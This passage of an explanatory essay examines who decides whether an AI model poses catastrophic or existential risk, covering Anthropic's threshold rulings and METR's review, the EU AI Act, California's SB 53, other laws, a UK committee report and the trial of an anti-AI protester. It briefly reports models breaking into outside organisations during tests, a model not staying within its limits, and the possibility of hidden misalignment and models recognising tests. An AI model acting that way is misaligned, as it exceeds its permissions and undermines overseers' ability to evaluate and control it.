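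The phrase also does little to protect the public if the company alone decides when it applies. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could automate much of the company's own research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on such assessments alone.

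That was a reasonable answer to a problem that will get worse. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out less and less. If every new model gets the same verdict, the verdict no longer distinguishes a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

### The decisions on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached the first but not the second.

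A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a first degree in science, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. At this level, Anthropic promises to filter requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users such as researchers. It also promises to keep trying to break its own safeguards, reward outsiders who break them, and protect the model's weights better.

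The threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model can replace rare expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several people who recently finished doctorates at leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to break its safeguards or steal its weights.

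This second finding matters more to the argument about extinction, because a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would presumably have to be new. A model that can't replace the necessary specialists is unlikely to be a direct threat by that route. This finding is also harder to check. Testers can give beginners a harmless laboratory task and see how far they get with the model's help. To learn whether a model can replace one of the world's best weapons specialists, they would have to know what such a person contributes, and nobody will run the whole experiment. Anthropic had also rewritten the definition of this threshold in May, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may be true, but the company wrote the rule, revised it and four months later applied it to its own product.

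Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the month before, has the kind of argument it uses for such a rating. The report deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and its main claims include the following:

- The models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
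- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such a hidden flaw, Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

Anthropic would be only somewhat confident of stopping a thoroughly misaligned model that got past its tests, so the low rating depends mostly on there being no such model. Yet Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may be better at acting in secret. Either possibility, if true, would weaken the evidence that the model has no hidden misalignment.

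"Low" also doesn't specify a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed flaw of this kind and a 40 percent chance that the defences then fail. The chance of a thoroughly misaligned model that nobody could stop would be 1 in 250. The model might never try to cause a catastrophe, but the chance of it trying would have to be 1 in 400 or less to bring the overall risk down to the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used as an example of an acceptable limit.

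METR has reviewed several of these reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of one report but agreed that the risk is low. This agreement gives Anthropic some support, because METR is well placed to notice a bad mistake. But a correct conclusion can rest on an argument that would fail for a more dangerous model.

### A threshold that may already be behind us

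In November 2026 Anthropic and an outside evaluator appeared to disagree about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" that is probably due to automation.

Dramatic acceleration means that progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in any long period before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly have caused a large part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. In July Anthropic added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

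When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated a speed-up of about 2 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, gave an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, and thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed".

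The evidence doesn't quite compel that conclusion. METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the lower end of its range is well below it. But Anthropic can't confidently say the true value is below the threshold, and under the rule OpenAI followed with Astra, that uncertainty would be reason enough to act.

METR's more damaging complaint was that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared it with the private version and other internal data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy,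 in the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, repeated a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The article does not specify which part, and it is weak evidence because an AI system wrote it under a human editor.

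Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" once it concludes that the model has crossed this threshold. Until it reaches that conclusion, it does not have to get an outside review of a risk report from which it has removed important information, and its remaining promises to delay do not apply.

### The pledge to pause

Those promises used to be broader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic dropped it when rewriting the policy in February 2026.

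Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now publishes one list of what it plans to do regardless of other developers and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

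Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which the public would most want somebody to stop.

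Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed the change among decisions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei answered Calvin at length with his own list, including very strict filters on biological questions and the delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were large sacrifices for the company, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

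Anthropic's argument is sound within limits, but any leading company can use it, and OpenAI had adopted a version of it a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. When several companies each reserve the right to follow the least careful, one reckless release can lead them all to relax their rules. Anthropic does promise to disclose publicly when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution to the overall risk small.

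The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it, as it had done with an earlier promise. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with third-level safeguards while part of that promise was unmet. Anthropic said that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

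A company can pause development without having pledged to. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that in November the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the decision shows what Anthropic's leaders wanted to do that month, and does not commit the company to pausing again.

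### Interests on both sides

Companies may understate danger because a finding that a model is too risky to release costs them revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing what KSL described as possibly the largest sale of shares ever. METR's complaint about the August report fits this suspicion but does not prove a motive. The suspicion also fits another item on Calvin's list, Anthropic's statement to Congress after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew from that position.

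Critics also suspect developers of exaggerating their models' dangers. Warning that a model is dangerous advertises its abilities, because customers can infer from a "Critical" rating for hacking that the model hacks extremely well. Warnings may also lead to expensive rules that a rich company can meet more easily than a new competitor.

A company gains by making its model sound powerful and well controlled. These two pressures affect different claims, so they don't cancel out. One would expect companies to exaggerate somewhat what their models can do, and to understate somewhat how often the models misbehave or how easily the safeguards fail. Claims that go against these interests deserve more trust. OpenAI had little to gain from the news that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its limits, since customers don't want a disobedient assistant, and it gave up a release. A low rating for misalignment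 is what a company would like to report, so it needs more outside support.

Developers can have a conflict of interest even when they are sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that a careful company will make others more careful, because staff and customers will prefer it and rivals will copy it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this has a moral reason to keep releasing strong models, which may be harder to resist than a financial one. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion have staked their careers on the opposite.

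### What outside evaluators can see and do

Outside evaluators are the usual remedy for these conflicts, and their access has improved greatly. For its pilot review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further and place evaluators inside Anthropic. The company announced the first of these arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026).

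According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluator |
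|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Material for one limited investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Wider | More internal information | Their findings, minus redactions they can publicly dispute | None named |
| Employee-like | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Much the same as at the wider level | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove specific information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate METR study, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster,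 which would make the danger worse. Both reasons may be good, but readers still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic because they can't check the evidence themselves.

METR has more reason to be candid than Anthropic does. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, and it uses some of that access for its own research. But NDTV notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An evaluator that is too harsh may not be given access again. Anthropic's rules are meant to limit this pressure by excluding organisations with a financial interest in the company and by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to approve the reviewers of its risk reports.

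The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on companies for money, and it sometimes tests models with their filters switched off, as it did in July 2026. But it is a research body, not a regulator, and relies on developers to give it models before release.

None of these evaluators can block a release. A bad report from METR might still lead Anthropic to hold one back, because it would embarrass the company, alarm its staff and perhaps frighten investors. But Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them, and its leaders can go ahead without waiting for the comments. Amodei seems to agree that this check is too weak. The framework for legislation that he proposed in November, as Mathur describes it, would have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the most advanced models, and would let regulators forbid a company to release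 one or even to use it internally.

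## Legislatures and regulators as judges

Only a law can force a developer to withdraw a model, though outside evaluators can embarrass the company. Legislators have mostly based their laws on things an official can count or check, such as how much computing power went into training, how many people a disaster would injure, or whether a company followed its own published plan. They have mostly avoided asking officials whether a model could end humanity, because nobody could enforce such a vague standard.

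### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model.

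An existential threat would meet this definition, but so would much smaller dangers. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to be permanent. It could cover the slow, accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe, because such damage harms society as a whole.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to move as the technology improves. A model released in 2028 with the abilities of a leading model from 2026 might therefore not qualify, although it could help somebody make a pathogen as well as the older model.

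Comparing capabilities takes time and skill, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). More computing power has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. But the total doesn't directly measure danger, and a cleverly designed model might be dangerous while staying below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

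A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if its arguments are not good enough. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) confirmed that the developer bears the burden of supplying the evidence.

### A developer that says its model is harmless

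Suppose a Canadian company plans a general assistant for speakers of Europe's smaller languages. The model will have 300 billion weights and train on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ in total, nearly three times the threshold.

The company is outside the EU, but the Act applies to it if it offers the model there. It should make this estimate before the main training run and then notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining its method. It attaches three arguments that the model is harmless.

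The company first argues that its model will be mediocre. Smaller trial versions were poor at programming and science, and the company forecasts that the full model will score far below the leading models. This is the right kind of argument because it challenges the presumption that the model is among the most advanced. The European Commission says the company should support the argument with actual or forecast test results, and ideally with details of the model's design, training data and expected tools.

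The company also promises filters to block dangerous requests. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, since the underlying risk remains and somebody has to keep managing it. The filters can still help the company meet its duties once the Commission has classified the model.

Finally, the company says that nobody could use its model to end humanity. This is probably true, but the model could still pose a systemic risk, because systemic risk includes many lesser harms.

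The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It looks at the forecast scores and at how far the model exceeds the computing threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the company a draft decision, let it see the file and hear its reply. Disputing the classification does not suspend the company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against theft.

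If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model an excellent programmer. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the condition.

If the company had kept quiet, the Commission could have designated the model anyway and fined the company. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 15 million euros for a company with a turnover of 200 million and 600 million for one with a turnover of 20 billion.

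Neither outcome settles whether the model is an existential threat. If the company wins, it has shown that its model is not among the most advanced. If it loses, the Commission has found only that the model may be among the most advanced, not that anyone could cause a catastrophe with it. ChatGPT's critics could not cite such a classification as proof that it is an existential threat, though the classification does give officials a legal reason to look more closely.

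### What it takes to stop a model in Europe

Although a developer has to show that its model does not belong in the risky class, the burden is on the Commission to justify acting against the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that refuses.

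To find the evidence, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the computers that run the model. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. METR, by comparison, works inside Anthropic only at the company's invitation. When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

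The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must find that the developer broke the law, but the finding need only be prima facie, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. If a developer had obeyed every rule and its model turned out to be dangerous anyway, the Commission would have to use its ordinary powers.

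The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. These powers therefore probably don't apply to the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In a statement on its enforcement powers, it called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and said it would use its formal powers where discussions were not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations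 and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in response to particular incidents. This was only a warning, and the formal steps so far had been requests for documents.

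### California's fifty people

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts a number on the harm. The law that the state enacted in September 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

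- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people are about one in every 160 million worldwide, so a model could meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk without being close to an existential threat. A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to give early warning. But the European definition could include a collapse that builds up over years from many smaller harms, while California's excludes it by requiring a "single incident".

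The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Somebody has to decide that before a disaster, when there are no deaths to count, and one honest person could draw the line at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, so the Canadian company's assistant would not qualify. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require official approval before a model is released or give anyone the power to withdraw one.

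*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach. Legislators face what the study calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, society may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the necessary expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

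Singer and colleagues point out that how well officials can check on companies depends on how detailed the companies' frameworks have to be, which companies the rules cover, and how officials sort through incident reports. It is hard to show that a company broke its promise if it promised only "appropriate safeguards". A promise that two outside teams will try to break the company's filters before every release is easier to check, because an official can ask for the teams' reports.

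Claims about the model itself are much harder to check. An official who reads that a model cannot help a beginner make a pathogen needs someone who can test that claim. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

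The evidence dilemma is harder to resolve when the danger is extinction, because collecting evidence helps only if smaller incidents give enough warning beforehand.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. This change matters more than any difference in the definitions, because the original bill would have made a model's danger a legal reason not to release it, while the final act mainly requires developers to describe the danger, manage it and report incidents.

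Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles California's but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These are compliance audits, so they should show whether a company did what it had committed to do. A company with a dangerous model could still pass if it faithfully followed a poor plan. But auditors may notice missing tests or altered records that a published report would not reveal. Connecticut's narrower law protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks.

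The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, so no official could use it to stop a company from releasing a model in which an auditor had found a serious danger.

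An accord can still help. The companies signed it publicly, so breaking it would be embarrassing, and the auditors may learn things that later legislators need. But officials can enforce the state laws even when a company no longer wants to cooperate.

Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways of shutting down dangerous systems. None had become law when he wrote. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, explains why passing one will be hard even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections. He counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster (prolonged debate used to block a bill), and 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans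 to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin expects easier progress on measures such as whistleblower protections and incident reports, and suggests adding other measures to spending bills that a president would find hard to veto.

### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has one of the best government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but no law on the safety of frontier models. On 18 November 2026 a committee of the House of Commons published a report on what was missing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found ten gaps:

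1. no definition of acceptable harms or thresholds of risk;
2. no legal power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside companies;
5. no required evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
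9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator that can halt a model needs to know what level of risk justifies doing so, and a developer can't show that its model is safe enough until somebody defines "enough". The committee heard that developers would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, but each company decides for itself what counts as unsafe.

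The committee proposes dividing the work. Ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

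This division makes sense because a scientist may be able to estimate the chance that a model helps somebody start a pandemic, but she has no special authority to decide what chance everybody else should accept. Rudner's argument about inductive risk also supports it, because judging how bad a mistake would be depends on values. Elected politicians may judge badly, especially if they want the investment that AI companies bring, but voters can remove them.

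After the report appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement. He proposed four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In the announcement, Burnham set no threshold of acceptable risk, and he asked companies to cooperate with the Institute without giving it the power to compel them.

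### Whether officials can judge a model

Many developers and some economists would say that officials are the wrong people to judge because they know less than the companies. Staffing and budget figures lend this some weight. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the American equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

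Officials don't need to know how to build a model to test one, and they can hire people who know more than they do. Experts also move between companies and governments. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but a regulator whose staff hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to rule against it. A small unit will also struggle if several companies release major models in the same month, but that problem supports a larger budget more than it supports letting companies judge themselves.

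Officials' dependence on what developers tell them is a harder problem. The Canadian company's forecasts would come from its own experiments, and California's attorney general starts from a framework that the developer wrote. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' information alone. Fines for misleading answers and protection for whistleblowers should help too.

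Access does not solve all of this. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers also decide what counts as a good test, and that these decisions look technical but are partly about values. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This may overstate the danger, but that is probably better than understating it. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a reassuringly low score, and an official who compared the two scores would draw the wrong conclusion.

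Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each choice. Officials could then compare companies and challenge the outliers without requiring every company to use the same method. This seems a modest and useful reform. It would show where a company had already decided for everyone how much risk is acceptable, though it would not settle that question.

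The limits of national law are the hardest of these problems to solve. The Commons committee observes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. The EU requires any company selling to Europeans to obey European rules, wherever it is based, which gives the European Commission influence over companies that want European customers. But if the Commission recalled a hosted model, people outside Europe could still use it, and a pandemic that began there with the model's help would still reach Europe. If the weights were open, Europeans who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.

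A regulator in one country can therefore reduce an existential risk but not remove it. The committee wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases, and to consider a treaty. It also says ministers should act at home without waiting for an agreement. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and many of the leading developers are American, so a binding agreement is unlikely while he is president.

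Anyone who believed in December 2026 that a particular model was an existential threat would have to make a different case to each government. In the EU, they could try to persuade the Commission or its scientific panel that the model posed a systemic risk. In California, they would do better to show that the developer had broken its own framework or misreported an incident. In the UK, they could only urge ministers to ask the company for help. The table compares the regimes, including the one the Commons committee proposes.

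| Regime | Harm that counts | Who assesses the model | Who bears the burden | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, with no minimum number of deaths | Developer, then the Commission or its experts | Developer to escape classification; Commission to justify a restriction | Commission, within the EU |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Developer | Developer to disclose; state to prove a violation | Developer only |
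| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Developer | Similar to California's | Developer only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Developer, with independent compliance audits from 2028 | Similar to California's | Developer only |
| White House Accord | None that an official can enforce | Companies and outside auditors | Nobody has a legal duty | Developer only |
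| British committee's proposal | Limits set by ministers | Developer and independent evaluators, with evidence from the AI Security Institute | Developer | A new regulator |

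## Courts, experts and the public as judges

People who believe an AI company is endangering everyone can act before a regulator agrees with them. In 2025 a few of them chained OpenAI's front door shut, and a San Francisco jury later had to decide whether the danger they believed in excused what one of them had done.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The protesters belonged to Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025 they chained and padlocked the door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

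Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if it prevented a more serious harm. The court quashed the lawyer's subpoena of Sam Altman, who once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", but Stuart Russell testified for her.

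In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge dismissed the business interference count, which her lawyer attributed to "first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven.

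California's standard wording for juries is in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). To succeed with this defence, Kaufmyn had to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
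5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The burden of proof is on the defendant, who has to show that each of the six is more likely true than not.

An existential threat from AI does not easily meet the requirement of an emergency. Under the Judicial Council's notes, the threatened harm must be in the immediate future, while most warnings of extinction are about models that nobody has built. Kaufmyn could answer that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster itself, as when a train with no radio is bound for a broken bridge and can only be stopped at the station. That is sound reasoning about risk, but the test in the notes is how soon the harm will come, and a jury may not accept a danger several years away as an emergency.

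The requirement that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative is almost as hard to meet. She could have protested on the sidewalk, lobbied legislators or gone to the newspapers. Under a 2002 California decision quoted in *P. v. Pettway CA3*, necessity may apply if there is no time to go to the authorities or if doing so "would be futile". Kaufmyn had a fair argument here, because in February 2025 no Californian regulator could halt a dangerous model. But whether lobbying is adequate depends on how much time is left, so she still had to show that the danger was close. After her sentence she said the group was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", which suggests that she still saw some use in ordinary politics.

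It is also hard to show that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm, because blocking an office does not stop a model that runs in data centres elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which sets out the federal version of the defence, requires that the defendant reasonably expected the conduct to prevent the harm. A protester might hope that publicity would eventually lead to a ban, but that is a much less direct and less certain way to prevent harm than pulling someone out of a fire.

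### What the verdict shows about AI

The verdict is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The AI researcher David Krueger, who supports Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected her necessity defence, according to NDTV. If so, the judge had let the jurors consider it, as a California judge must when there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it. But the defence fails if one of its six elements is missing, and jurors don't specify which one in their verdict. A juror who was certain that AI would kill everyone by 2040 could still have convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the sidewalk.

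District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn said that the verdict, after Russell's testimony, "really made me disappointed in humans."

An acquittal would not have shown that AI is an existential threat either. The jury considers each of the six elements separately. If it had thought each was 60 percent likely and independent of the others, Kaufmyn would have met the standard on all of them, but the chance that all six were true would have been only about 5 percent (0.6⁶). An acquittal also would not have been a finding about the version of ChatGPT then in use, because Kaufmyn's complaint was about the race to build superintelligence rather than a particular model.

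### Extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Several weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, Elon Musk's lawyers tried to put Russell's views on extinction before a federal jury in Oakland. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused Altman and others of breaking their promise to keep it a non-profit. On 30 April 2026, before the jurors entered, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo objected that "we all could die because of AI", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

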